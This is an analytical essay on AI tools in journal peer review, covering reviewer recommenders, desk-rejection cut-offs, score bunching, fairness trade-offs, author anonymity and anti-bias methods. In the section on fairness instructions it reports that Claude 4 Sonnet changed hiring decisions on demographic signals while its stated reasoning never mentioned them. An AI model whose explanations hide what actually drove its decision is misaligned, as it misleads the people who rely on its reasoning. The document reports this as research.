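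The country in the prompt had the largest effect on the ethnic and geographical mix of the list. The models received an instruction such as "You are a recruiter in Japan", but nothing in the prompt asked for local experts. Prompts that named Japan produced lists with the most prominent scholars and the least ethnic and geographical variety. The share of recommended people who worked in the named country was about 18 percentage points higher for Japan than for Germany, and about 30 points lower for Ecuador than for Germany. A tool that includes the editor's or publisher's location in its hidden instructions could unintentionally change the reviewer pool.

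Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the result for Japan could partly reflect errors in databases, which sometimes merge the publication records of Asian researchers whose names look the same in Latin letters. The merged record then looks like that of one very prominent scholar. A conventional recommender would have the same problem, and could also match a manuscript to one person's expertise but send the invitation to the other.

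The language of the prompt and the user's role made almost no difference. The choice of model strongly affected whether the answer was usable, but explained little of the variation in who appeared on the list. This can be consistent with the differences between models in the physics benchmark, because a gap between two models' averages can be real and still be small compared with the variation between prompts.

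All three audits tested expert recommendation in general, not a product that journals use. None of them gave the models a manuscript or checked whether the people named would write a good review. Many of the models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. The audits are best used as a list of things to check. Espín-Noboa and Méndez recommend generating candidates separately from matching them to real people and finding sources for each recommendation. An editor could then see whether a bad suggestion came from the model or from the database.

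### Attempts to widen the pool

Some journals and companies present reviewer-recommendation tools as a way to find reviewers editors would not have thought of. *eLife* developed PeerScout, an open-source tool, to help its editors look beyond their own contacts. Outsiders can inspect PeerScout's code to see how it produces its suggestions, which is rarely possible with a commercial product.

Prophy, which sells a reviewer finder, advertises filters for editors who want a more varied pool of reviewers by characteristics such as career stage, gender and region. Elsevier promotes Find Reviewers, with its list of volunteers, as a way to make peer review more inclusive.

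These claims are plausible because an editor relying on memory chooses from a small and rather biased set of reviewers. Editors tend to choose reviewers of their own gender, as the study of the Frontiers journals found, so even a mediocre search tool might widen the pool. But there seems to be no public comparison of a journal's reviewers before and after it adopted any of these three tools. A vendor could provide one fairly easily by reporting the share of first-time reviewers, their countries and career stages, and editors' ratings of their reports.

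Filters cannot find people who are missing from the database, and a gender filter may have to guess from first names. The audits described above also guessed this way, and left many people unclassified because their names were rare, ambiguous or reduced to initials. Volunteer lists partly solve the first problem because people can add themselves, but they favour those who hear about the list and have time to review. A journal could invite researchers from under-represented regions to join, then check whether editors choose them.

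A tool that finds new reviewers also makes more work for editors, because they know less about these reviewers. Pairing a first-time reviewer with an experienced one would reduce the risk of a poor decision and give the newcomer a record that later searches can use.

### Ranking reviewers by reputation

A proposed algorithm that caused a dispute in 2024 would push selection in the other direction. It rates reviewers by how many citations the papers they reviewed later received. *Nature* reported on the proposal and critics' warnings about bias in *Algorithm ranks peer reviewers by reputation*.

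The idea has some merit. Reviewing is mostly invisible work, and a public measure could reward people who do it well. Editors already rely on reputation, and an explicit formula is easier to criticise than a private impression.

Citations to the papers someone has reviewed are a poor measure of their reviewing. They depend on a paper's topic, its authors and the journal, none of which the reviewer controls. Someone who reviews taxonomy papers will look worse than someone who reviews immunology papers, unless the formula adjusts for the field. Even with that adjustment, a reviewer who specialises in replications or negative results would probably score badly. Reviewers also get little credit for stopping an unsound paper, which is one of the most useful things they do. First-time reviewers have no score, so an editor who ranks by reputation will rarely reach them.

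Editors could get a better measure by rating each review on whether it found real problems and explained them clearly, without looking at what happened to the paper afterwards. These ratings could still be biased, but they would at least measure the quality of the reviews.

### Sharing good reviewers between papers

Even a perfect recommender cannot give every paper the best reviewer, because one person may be the best choice for more papers than they can review. Conferences face this problem when they assign thousands of papers at once. They usually choose the assignment with the highest total match between papers and reviewers, which can leave an unusual paper with a reviewer who barely understands it.

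In this small example, three reviewers can each take one of three papers, two conventional and one unusual. The numbers are scores from 0 to 1 for how well each reviewer matches each paper.

| Paper | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional paper A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Conventional paper B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Unusual paper | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The assignment with the highest possible total, 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.95, gives paper A to Reviewer 1, paper B to Reviewer 2 and the unusual paper to Reviewer 3. Reviewer 1 is the only one who knows much about the unusual paper but is an even better match for paper A, so the unusual paper goes to someone who knows little about it.

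Stelmakh, Shah and Singh designed an algorithm to prevent this, which they describe in *PeerReview4All* (2018). It looks for the assignment in which the worst-served paper does as well as possible:

maximise the minimum, over all papers *p*, of Σ *s*(*r*, *p*)

Here *s*(*r*, *p*) is the match between reviewer *r* and paper *p*, and the sum covers the reviewers assigned to that paper. In the example, the algorithm assigns Reviewer 1 to the unusual paper, raising its match from 0.10 to 0.40. It then does the same for the remaining papers. Papers A and B could get matches of 0.50 and 0.60, or of 0.60 and 0.90, so it chooses the second pair. The total is 1.90, only 0.05 below the maximum. Finding the exact best assignment becomes very hard when each paper needs several reviewers, so the algorithm approximates it.

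The trade is sometimes worse. Suppose no available reviewer understands a paper, and the best possible change would raise its match from 0.05 to 0.06. An algorithm that always puts the worst-served paper first might take an excellent reviewer away from another paper for that small gain. A journal would do better to look for someone outside the pool, or to set a minimum match and have an editor handle any paper that falls below it.

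Most journals assign papers one at a time as they arrive, so they cannot use this method directly. They still have the same shortage, because a reviewer who accepts a conventional paper will probably decline an unusual one later that week. A journal could assign reviewers in weekly batches, or flag reviewers with rare expertise so that editors save them for papers that need it.

The fairness of the result also depends on the match scores. If the database held little information about Reviewer 1 and the tool scored the reviewer's match with the unusual paper at 0.10, the algorithm would not make the switch.

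### Testing a recommender on past manuscripts

A journal can test a recommender on about 100 past manuscripts, including some that cross fields or use rare methods. It should run the tool as editors would use it and save the list of candidates at every step. Two or three specialists per manuscript then judge, without seeing rank or citation counts, whether each suggested person could review it. They should also judge the reviewers whom editors invited, with the two lists mixed together. Without this comparison, the journal might reject a tool for a fault that its own editors share.

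The specialists should also name suitable people whom the tool missed. The journal can then check the saved lists to see where each person dropped out. If most were absent from the database, a new ranking formula won't help. If most were on the list but ranked below the top ten, the journal could reduce the weight on citations or show editors more names.

An identity-swap audit also works for reviewer recommendations, as long as the tester compares the candidate lists from before the conflict check. The lists should differ after that check, because different authors have different collaborators. If they differ before it, the tool is using the authors' identities to choose reviewers.

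Finally, the journal should count how many different people the tool suggests. Suppose it suggests ten reviewers for each of 100 manuscripts on a wide range of topics. If those 1,000 suggestions include only 150 different people, the tool is probably sending editors back to the same busy reviewers.

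## Setting the cut-off for desk rejection

A scoring tool affects authors mainly through its cut-off, the score below which a journal rejects a manuscript or flags it for rejection. A higher cut-off sends reviewers fewer weak papers but rejects more good ones. Deciding which of these errors is worse takes a value judgement that can't be made from the scores alone. The cut-off also determines how much a small bias matters. LLM scores often bunch in a narrow band, and if the cut-off falls within that band, a penalty of less than one point can keep many of a group's papers from reaching reviewers.

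### Weak papers stopped and good papers lost

A test of AIPR, a commercial tool that scores manuscripts from 0 to 100, gives real numbers for this trade. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, ran it on 300 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, half of them accepted. Given one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the tool scored the accepted one higher about 82% of the time. The published score bands show what four possible cut-offs would have done:

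| Reject papers scoring below | Rejected papers stopped (of 150) | Accepted papers lost (of 150) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 53 | 6 |
| 67 | 93 | 18 |
| 70 | 118 | 49 |
| 72 | 135 | 81 |

Raising the cut-off from 64 to 67 rejects 40 more weak papers and 12 more good ones. Raising it again to 70 rejects only 25 more weak papers but another 31 good ones.

To choose between these, an editor has to compare the costs. Let *p* be the chance that a paper with a given score is good enough to accept, *L* the cost of losing a good paper and *W* the cost of reviewing a weak one. Rejecting the paper has an average cost of *pL*, and reviewing it has an average cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. Rejection is the cheaper choice when:

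*p* < *W* / (*W* + *L*)

An editor who considers losing a good paper five times as bad as wasting a review should reject papers with less than a one-in-six chance of being good enough. At ICLR's acceptance rate of 27.4%, about one in ten papers scoring 64 to 66 would be good enough, and about one in three of those scoring 67 to 69, so this editor would set the cut-off at 67. An editor who considered the two mistakes equally bad would set it at 72 and lose more than half of the good papers.

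A "good" paper here is simply one that ICLR accepted. Georgantas cites experiments at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, which found that about half of the accepted papers would change if the review were repeated, so some of the losses in the table are debatable. Georgantas founded AIPR, but fixed the hypotheses before comparing any scores with decisions and released the data.

Reviewers lose time when a weak paper passes the cut-off, while the author of a good paper that is rejected loses weeks and perhaps the right readers. Rejecting good papers can also harm the journal's credibility, which Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model as the share of genuine contributions among the papers it endorses. In their model, triage that wrongly excludes genuine papers can shorten the queue and still lower that share.

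Editors who triage without an AI tool face the same trade-off. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) argues that they decide on partial information, so a surge in submissions makes them more likely to reject innovative work that they have no time to evaluate.

### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Rudner argued that this risk makes value judgements unavoidable in science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

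An editor who desk-rejects a paper accepts the hypothesis that it does not deserve reviewers' time. The editor should want stronger evidence for this if the journal is the only outlet for a small field than if the author has ten similar journals to choose from.

Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* applies the argument to laboratory studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in animals. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. Reducing both errors takes a better experiment, such as one with more animals. Similarly, moving a scoring tool's cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and the journal needs a more accurate tool to reduce both.

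The best-known objection is that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which takes the same kind of judgement. This reply is clever but not quite convincing, since a scientist can report an estimate with its margin of error without treating it as settled.

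Douglas gives a stronger reply to a version of the objection from Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, who held that weighing the consequences is not the scientist's job. She answers that people act on what scientists tell them, and that scientists also take risks earlier, when they choose methods and decide how to classify unclear data. The people who use the results never see those choices, so they cannot weigh the consequences themselves.

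Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) resist this conclusion, arguing in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* that thresholds based on social values run into the same difficulty as thresholds based on evidence alone. They have a point, because a journal can't settle whether its cut-off should be 66 or 67 by consulting its values. But their argument concerns accepting scientific claims, and a desk rejection is an action that affects an author. Even people who want to keep values out of scientific belief can agree that decisions about how to act involve values.

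### Showing the editor a score or a verdict

A tool that reports a score seems to follow the division of labour that Jeffrey and McMullin wanted, in which the vendor measures and the editor decides. This works only if the editor knows what the score means. A score of 67 from AIPR is not a 67% chance of acceptance. To interpret it, the journal would have to score its own past submissions and work out how often papers at each level turned out to be good.

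Douglas's point about earlier choices still applies. AIPR's overall score weights novelty twice as heavily as rigour, so its developer has made a value judgement before any editor picks a cut-off.

A verdict such as "reject" or "weaker fit" also includes a cut-off, which reflects somebody else's view of how bad it is to reject a good paper or let through a weak one. An editor cannot tell how strict that cut-off is from how generously the same model scores papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found that GPT-4o gave papers much higher ratings than human reviewers did. Yet when deciding on 230 papers from their reviews, the model accepted only 44, while the conference had accepted 107. All 44 were among the 107, so a journal that had used these verdicts for desk rejection would have lost the other 63, or 59% of the papers it wanted.

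A journal can ask the vendor to show each manuscript's score and the chance of acceptance at that score. The journal can then set the cut-off itself. If the vendor will only supply a verdict, the journal should at least find out how many good papers the tool rejects.

### How a small penalty grows at the cut-off

Suppose, for illustration, that a tool's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the journal sends papers scoring above 80 to review. The journal would send 15.9% of papers, close to the 17.4% that *Science* sent in the records described earlier. Now suppose that the tool takes 0.7 points off the papers of one group of authors. That is 1% of the average score, about the size of the penalty that Howell and colleagues measured for less prestigious universities. The share of the group's papers sent to review would fall from 15.9% to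 14.2%, a reduction of about 10%.

The same penalty has a larger effect when scores are closer together. With a standard deviation of 3 and a cut-off of 73, again one standard deviation above the average, the group's share above the cut-off falls from 15.9% to 10.9%, a drop of about 31%.

| Standard deviation | Cut-off | Sent to review without penalty | Sent to review with 0.7-point penalty | Relative fall |
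| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80 | 15.9% | 14.2% | 10% |
| 3 | 73 | 15.9% | 10.9% | 31% |
| 10 | 60 | 84.1% | 82.4% | 2% |
| 10 | 50 | 97.7% | 97.3% | 0.4% |

At a lenient cut-off, most papers pass by a wide margin and the penalty barely changes the group's share, but some authors still miss out on review because of it. A cut-off of 60 adds about 17 rejections per 1,000 of the group's papers, slightly more than a cut-off of 80 does. The number drops to 4 only when the cut-off is so low that few papers score near it.

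The penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the spread of scores. If a tool with bunched scores had a proportionately smaller penalty, 0.21 points in this example, the fall would again be 10%. A journal should therefore divide the penalty it finds in an identity-swap audit by the standard deviation of scores across its own submissions.

The risk in the example is a prediction, and nobody has yet measured it on real rejections. In an audit using published papers, Howell and colleagues found that desk rejections barely changed, but they expect the penalty to persist, and perhaps widen, among manuscripts closer to rejection.

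Scores also vary randomly between runs. When Georgantas gave the model behind AIPR a one-paragraph prompt, its scores for the same paper typically had a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the variation follows a bell curve, a paper whose average score is one point above the cut-off would fall below it on 36% of runs. AIPR's full instructions reduced the standard deviation to 0.7 points, which would lower that figure to 8%. The comparison used only ten papers, and some of the larger variation with the short prompt may reflect a wider range of scores. Averaging several runs would reduce the noise with any prompt but would leave a consistent penalty unchanged.

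### How tightly the scores bunch

LLM reviewers often compress their ratings into a narrow range, but how narrow depends on the model. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or 7, regardless of quality. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, two open models given only the text produced average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 for clear rejects, borderline papers and clear accepts. Human reviewers gave the same three groups average scores of 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. A cut-off of 7.1 on the models' scores would reject papers almost at random.

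A newer model, GPT-5, did better in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models on 50 ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5's scores averaged 6.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0, while human scores averaged 4.3 with a standard deviation of 1.9. The human standard deviation includes disagreement between reviewers of the same paper. Averaging each paper's human scores first reduces it to about 1.2, so GPT-5's scores were only slightly more bunched. They also correlated moderately with the human averages (0.62). Llama 4 and Qwen3 both averaged 7.9, and their scores had no significant relationship with the human ones.

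LLMs inflate scores most for weak papers, the ones triage is supposed to stop. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), papers that people rated 2.5 or lower on average got at least a 3 from the LLMs, while papers that people rated 7 or higher had less inflated scores. Sharma and colleagues found a milder version of this among reviewers who used an LLM to help write their reviews. These reviewers rated weak papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviewers did, but rated good papers about the same.

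A cut-off that suits one model may not suit another. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models rate 300 ICLR 2026 papers. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the median score was 6 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the medians were 8 and 6. A journal that rejected everything below 6 would let through at least half of the rejected papers if it used Gemini, but would stop at least half of them if it used either of the other two models.

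Even an upgrade from the same vendor can change the scores. The AIPR table above comes from the version that runs on GPT-5.4-mini, where the lowest fifth of papers scored 63 or less. When Georgantas scored 100 of the papers with the full GPT-5.4, the lowest group included scores up to 70, and the conference had rejected every paper in it. A journal that kept its cut-off of 64 after the upgrade would stop very few papers. The full version ranked papers at least as well as the one-paragraph prompt did, but a cut-off of 60 was almost useless with it because nearly every paper scored higher.

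Georgantas calls the compression a feature, since a stable score close to the conference's standard is easier to act on than a noisy one. Stability is useful, but more than half of the 300 papers scored between 64 and 71, so moving the cut-off by a few points changes many decisions, as does a small bias in the scores.

### How well the scores match decisions

A journal also needs to know whether low-scoring papers are the ones its editors would reject. The evidence is moderately good for recent commercial models and poor for many open ones. All three models in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none could distinguish the best papers, which the conference chose for talks, from those it accepted as posters. This matters less for triage than for awarding prizes, because triage only has to find the weak papers.

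Simple agreement rates can be misleading. In Sharma and colleagues' data, 73.8% of LLM-assisted reviews agreed with the final decision, compared with 77.7% of other reviews. But when LLM-assisted reviewers disagreed with the decision on a middling paper, 91.6% of the time they had recommended accepting a paper that the conference rejected. In the study of two open models, an LLM acting as editor, given the review scores, matched the conference's decision 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of 6 or more.

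Shen and colleagues also show why a journal should compare a tool with a trivial rule. Their best set-up put transplantation papers in the correct quarter of the journal rankings 35% of the time, and within one quarter of the correct one 78% of the time. But the sample had equal numbers of papers from each quarter, so answering "second quarter" every time would have been within one quarter about 75% of the time. The models tended to choose the middle quarters, which makes an answer more likely to be nearly right but is a poor way to find papers to reject.

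### Equal error rates and equal meaning

A journal may want its cut-off to be fair to authors from different countries or fields. It could require that the tool makes mistakes at the same rate for each group, or that papers that pass are equally likely to be accepted in each group. In general, the tool cannot meet both requirements if the groups' true acceptance rates differ.

In this invented example, each group submits 2,000 papers. A fair panel would accept 40% of group A's papers and 20% of group B's.

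| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal meaning of a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good papers submitted | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Weak papers submitted | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Good papers passed | 640 | 320 | 200 |
| Weak papers passed | 240 | 320 | 75 |
| Good papers wrongly rejected | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Weak papers wrongly passed | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Passed papers that are good | 73% | 50% | 73% |

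If error rates are equal across groups, a pass is much weaker evidence of quality for group B, because more of that group's papers are weak and can pass by mistake. The journal can make a pass equally strong evidence for both groups by being stricter with group B, but then it rejects half of that group's good papers.

The conflict follows from a short formula. Let *b* be the share of a group's papers that are good, *t* the share of good papers that pass and *f* the share of weak papers that pass. Then:

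share of passed papers that are good = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* is not, the result must differ between the groups unless the tool passes no weak papers, so that *f* is zero. A more accurate tool therefore reduces the conflict, but no real tool removes it.

Numerical scores have the same problem. If a score of 70 means the same chance of acceptance for both groups, a single cut-off at 70 will usually reject a larger share of the good papers from the group with the lower acceptance rate.

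Past acceptance rates may also be unfair. Nobody knows how much of the gap in acceptance rates between North American and Chinese papers at *Science* reflects quality. If past reviewers underrated Chinese papers, making the scores match their decisions would preserve that bias.

For desk rejection, the share of good papers wrongly rejected seems the more important measure. A good paper should not face worse odds because other papers from the same country are weaker. But equalising that share across countries could require a different cut-off for each, which few journals would want to explain to authors. A single cut-off low enough to lose few good papers from any group is easier to defend, though it means more reviewing.

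### Rejecting, ranking, flagging or asking a second editor

Automatic rejection saves the most time, but every mistake is final unless the author appeals. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) proposes a limited, as yet untested version. Three LLMs score each manuscript from 1 to 5 on four criteria. By default, they can send a paper back for revision but cannot reject it. Authors can choose in advance to allow automatic rejection, which happens when at least two models score the same criterion below 3.5.

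The consent is a good idea, but the rule is harsher than it looks. If all three models gave a paper 5 on three criteria and 3 on clarity, its average would be 4.5. It would pass easily under the default policy but fail under this rule.

Using three models also protects sound papers less if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that each model wrongly gives a low score on 10% of criteria. If their mistakes are independent, at least two models will wrongly give a low score on the same criterion 2.8% of the time. About 11% of sound papers will then fail at least one of the four criteria, compared with 34% if all three models make the same mistakes.

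Boos also reports that the Committee on Publication Ethics bars editors from using generative AI to produce editorial assessments or publication decisions, but argues that triage is neither. That argument is hard to accept when no person has seen the rejection.

Ranking the queue by score avoids a fixed cut-off, so it works better when a new model raises every score. However, if editors have time to read only the top 200 of 1,000 papers, position 200 becomes the cut-off. When scores are bunched together, ranking also makes some papers wait longer than others because of tiny differences in score.

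Flagging leaves every rejection to an editor, and it is the only use of AIPR that Georgantas defends. A good paper with a low score then takes up some of an editor's time instead of being lost, provided that the editor really does look at it again. With the cut-off at 67, editors would look again at 111 of the 300 papers in the sample, including the 18 good ones that automatic rejection would have turned away.

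The fourth option is to send papers near the cut-off to a second editor, since a small bias or an unlucky run can change the decision on them. In the illustrative example with a cut-off of 80, the 0.7-point penalty changes the decision only for papers that would otherwise have scored between 80 and 80.7. If a second editor read everything between 78 and 82, all of those papers would be read again, and the editor would have to read about 10% of submissions. With the bunched scores and a cut-off of 73, a band of the same width would cover 32%.

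For most journals, the best choice is probably to have the tool flag papers and a second editor check those near the cut-off. A journal that must reject some papers automatically should do so only at scores where its own records show almost no good papers. It should also send a random sample of the rejected papers to review to check that this remains true.

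## Reducing bias by changing what the tool sees and how it is asked

The most direct way to stop a tool favouring famous universities is to withhold the university's name. Software can follow that rule more strictly than a person can, although a model may still recognise a paper from its title or topic. Telling a model to be fair is less dependable. In hiring tests, such instructions stopped working once the prompts became realistic. Averaging repeated scores makes a tool more consistent but does not remove its bias. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from human reviewers or from hiring, so a journal will have to test them on its own manuscripts.

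### Hiding names from people

The *American Economic Review* ran the classic trial of author anonymity between 1987 and 1989, with 1,498 papers. According to Snodgrass's *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*, the journal assigned every other arriving paper to double-anonymous review. An assistant removed the author's name and institution from the title page and usually scanned the first page for other clues.

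In *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, Blank (1991) found that referees were more critical and acceptance rates were lower when authors were anonymous. Acceptance rates fell most for authors outside academia or at universities just below the top rank, by more than seven percentage points for some groups. Anonymity made little difference to authors at top-ranked or low-ranked universities.

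Later papers often misdescribe this result. Howell and colleagues cite the trial as showing lower acceptance for authors at top-ranked institutions, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite it as showing modest gains for women and for lower-ranked institutions. Blank's own summary supports neither claim. Largent and Snodgrass (2016), in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, report that the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates shrank from 3.8 points to 1, but the change was not statistically significant and came mostly from a fall in men's acceptance rate, from 15% to 11%. Referees identified 45.6% of the authors whose names the journal had hidden, so the trial probably understates the effect of complete anonymity.

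Two newer experiments had each paper reviewed both with and without the authors' names. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) had four reviewers assess each paper submitted to a web-search conference, and only two of the four saw the names. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. Reviewers had bid for the papers they wanted to review, so those who saw names may have picked papers they already expected to like.

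Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided that problem by assigning reviewers at random to 657 submissions to a neuroscience conference. When reviewers saw the names, they scored papers by students almost a quarter of a standard deviation below the rest. Anonymity reduced that gap by over 60% and the gap between higher- and lower-ranked institutions by about 30%, but had no significant effect by gender. It did not make selection noticeably worse. Five years later, the papers that anonymous review would have selected had about as many citations as those that named review would have selected, and Uchida could rule out an average difference of more than five citations.

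A third conference experiment, with 530 submissions, was less favourable to anonymity. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports that anonymity did not remove every inequity, and that blinded and unblinded review agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, partly because reviews are noisy. Even so, showing authors' names did not make reviews reliable or valid enough to justify the risk.

The *American Economic Review* nevertheless abandoned double-anonymous review in 2011. Robeyns (2011), *Should the American Economic Review drop double-anonymous review?*, reproduced the publisher's announcement, which said that search engines were making anonymity less effective. Another reason was that referees who don't know the author cannot spot a conflict of interest. Both objections are weaker for software, because a journal can cut a scoring tool off from the web and check for conflicts with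 a separate program that sees the names.

### Hiding names from software

Hiding authors' names from human reviewers can fail because reviewers know their field well enough to recognise an author, and they cannot then forget the name. In the studies that Largent and Snodgrass collected, anonymity succeeded for between 53% and 79% of reviews or reviewers. A language model with no web access has only its training and the text it is given, so, as Howell and colleagues point out, a journal can remove the names mechanically and verify that they are gone.

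Removing authors' names from a manuscript can fail to hide who wrote it if that information was in the model's training data. When Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names and the journal's identifiers from the ten papers in their audit, GPT-4o mini still identified who wrote six of them. The published versions had appeared after the model's training ended, but its training data already included the titles and names from preprints, working papers and press coverage. The researchers therefore altered the titles and abstracts before the audit.

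A model may also guess the author of a paper it has never seen. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested this by giving two open models the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models' stated training cut-offs and asking them to pick each paper's last author from five researchers.

| Who guessed, and the alternatives offered | Correct first choice |
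| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 20% |
| Human researchers, authors of similar papers | 11% |
| Llama 3 70B, authors of similar papers from OpenAlex | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, authors of similar papers from Semantic Scholar | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, authors from any field | 69% |

When all five candidates worked on similar topics, the models did about twice as well as chance. Gloire and Mitra stress that the models did almost four times as well as people, but chance is the better baseline because the 20 human researchers did worse than random guessing, which suggests a problem with the human test. The models seem to have relied on what a researcher usually studies, which no journal can remove from a manuscript.

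In practice, an editor's tool also has no list of five names to choose from. When Gloire and Mitra let the models name anyone, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. Neither study tested whether recognising an author changed the score a model gave the paper.

### Checking that a manuscript is anonymous

Authors are not reliable at removing clues themselves. In one study that Largent and Snodgrass describe, 34% of manuscripts at two radiology journals contained potentially identifying information despite explicit instructions. The commonest slips were authors' initials in the text, citations of their own work in press, phrases that marked earlier papers as theirs, and an institution's name in a figure or in the text. A journal could use this procedure on a sample of a few hundred submissions:

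1. Remove names, affiliations, email addresses, acknowledgements and grant numbers. Replace the names of hospitals and ethics committees with neutral descriptions.
2. Rewrite self-citations in the third person, so that "our earlier trial" becomes "an earlier trial". Withhold references to the authors' unpublished work.
3. Extract the text into a new file with a random number as its name. This discards the author field, tracked changes and other hidden file data.
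4. Turn off web search, and ask the model who wrote each paper. Then ask it to choose between the real author and four people who work on the same topic.
5. Repeat the identity-swap audit from the submission form onwards. Put different authors on copies of the same manuscript and let the software strip them.

After step 5, the text that reaches the model should be identical for every copy. The journal can check this by comparing the files before it pays for any scores. Any difference between them shows where there is a leak.

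The guesses in step 4 are harder to interpret. With 100 papers, random guessing would get about 12 to 28 right in most tests, so 45 correct answers would mean the model was not guessing at random. If the journal finds no leak in the files, the model is probably using the topic or its memory of a preprint.

The journal can then estimate how much recognition affects the score. It rewords the titles and abstracts of some papers the model recognised and some it didn't, keeping the claims the same, and scores both versions. Suppose rewording lowers the scores of the recognised papers by 0.8 points and the others by 0.3. Rewording itself accounts for roughly 0.3 points, so recognition added an estimated 0.5. The estimate is rough because rewording may affect the scores of well-known papers differently.

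Rewording makes sense as a test but not as a routine step, because it may change the author's claims. The other drawbacks are modest. A model without access to an author's earlier papers may fail to detect that a manuscript repeats them, so a separate program should check for this. The journal should also set its cut-off again after hiding the names. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that adding any author line to an anonymous paper changed many decisions, and removing one could do the same.

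Anonymity also leaves alone any bias that comes from the text, such as a penalty for questionnaires or heavy hedging.

### Telling the model to be fair

An instruction to ignore the author's background is easy to add, and similar instructions worked in early hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated those tests and then made them more like real hiring. They studied job candidates, not manuscripts, but in both cases a model reads a document and decides whether it should go further.

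Researchers gave models real résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the race and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even with the anti-bias instructions still in place. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity language on one company's careers page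 caused the gaps, but the gaps remained after they deleted it.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. Three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, then came back when the prompt limited selection to the top 10%. This is a problem for journals, which are quite likely to tell a triage model to be selective.

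The explanations did not reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. None of its reasoning mentioned race or gender.

Every realistic prompt already contained an instruction, so the results show that the instructions were not enough, though the gaps might have been larger without them. How far this applies to manuscripts is uncertain. Howell and colleagues recommend hiding names over asking for fairness, but they rely on the hiring research and did not test an instruction themselves. Instructions could also affect bias about institutional prestige differently from bias about race and gender.

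A journal can test whether an instruction to ignore names works by running the identity-swap audit with and without it, using the full working prompt. Suppose that a famous university adds 0.8 points to a score without the instruction. If it adds 0.2 with the instruction, the instruction has removed most of the effect. If it lowers the score by 0.4 instead, the model has overcorrected. Removing the names makes the instruction largely unnecessary, so it is mainly worth testing for clues that the journal cannot remove.

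### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a method that changes the model's internal processing. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, and shifting the activations along that direction makes the model represent a person as more male or more female.

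To find the direction for race, they ran the model on invented scenarios about Black and white people, averaged the activations for each group and, after some rescaling, took the difference. They did the same for gender. Then, whenever the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Here *v* is the original list of activations, *u* is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and *b* is the midpoint. The term *v* · *u* measures how far the activations lie along the direction. If one group averages 3 on this measure and the other 1, the midpoint is 2. Résumés at 3 and 1 both move to 2, so the model can no longer use that direction to distinguish them. Everything else in the activations stays the same.

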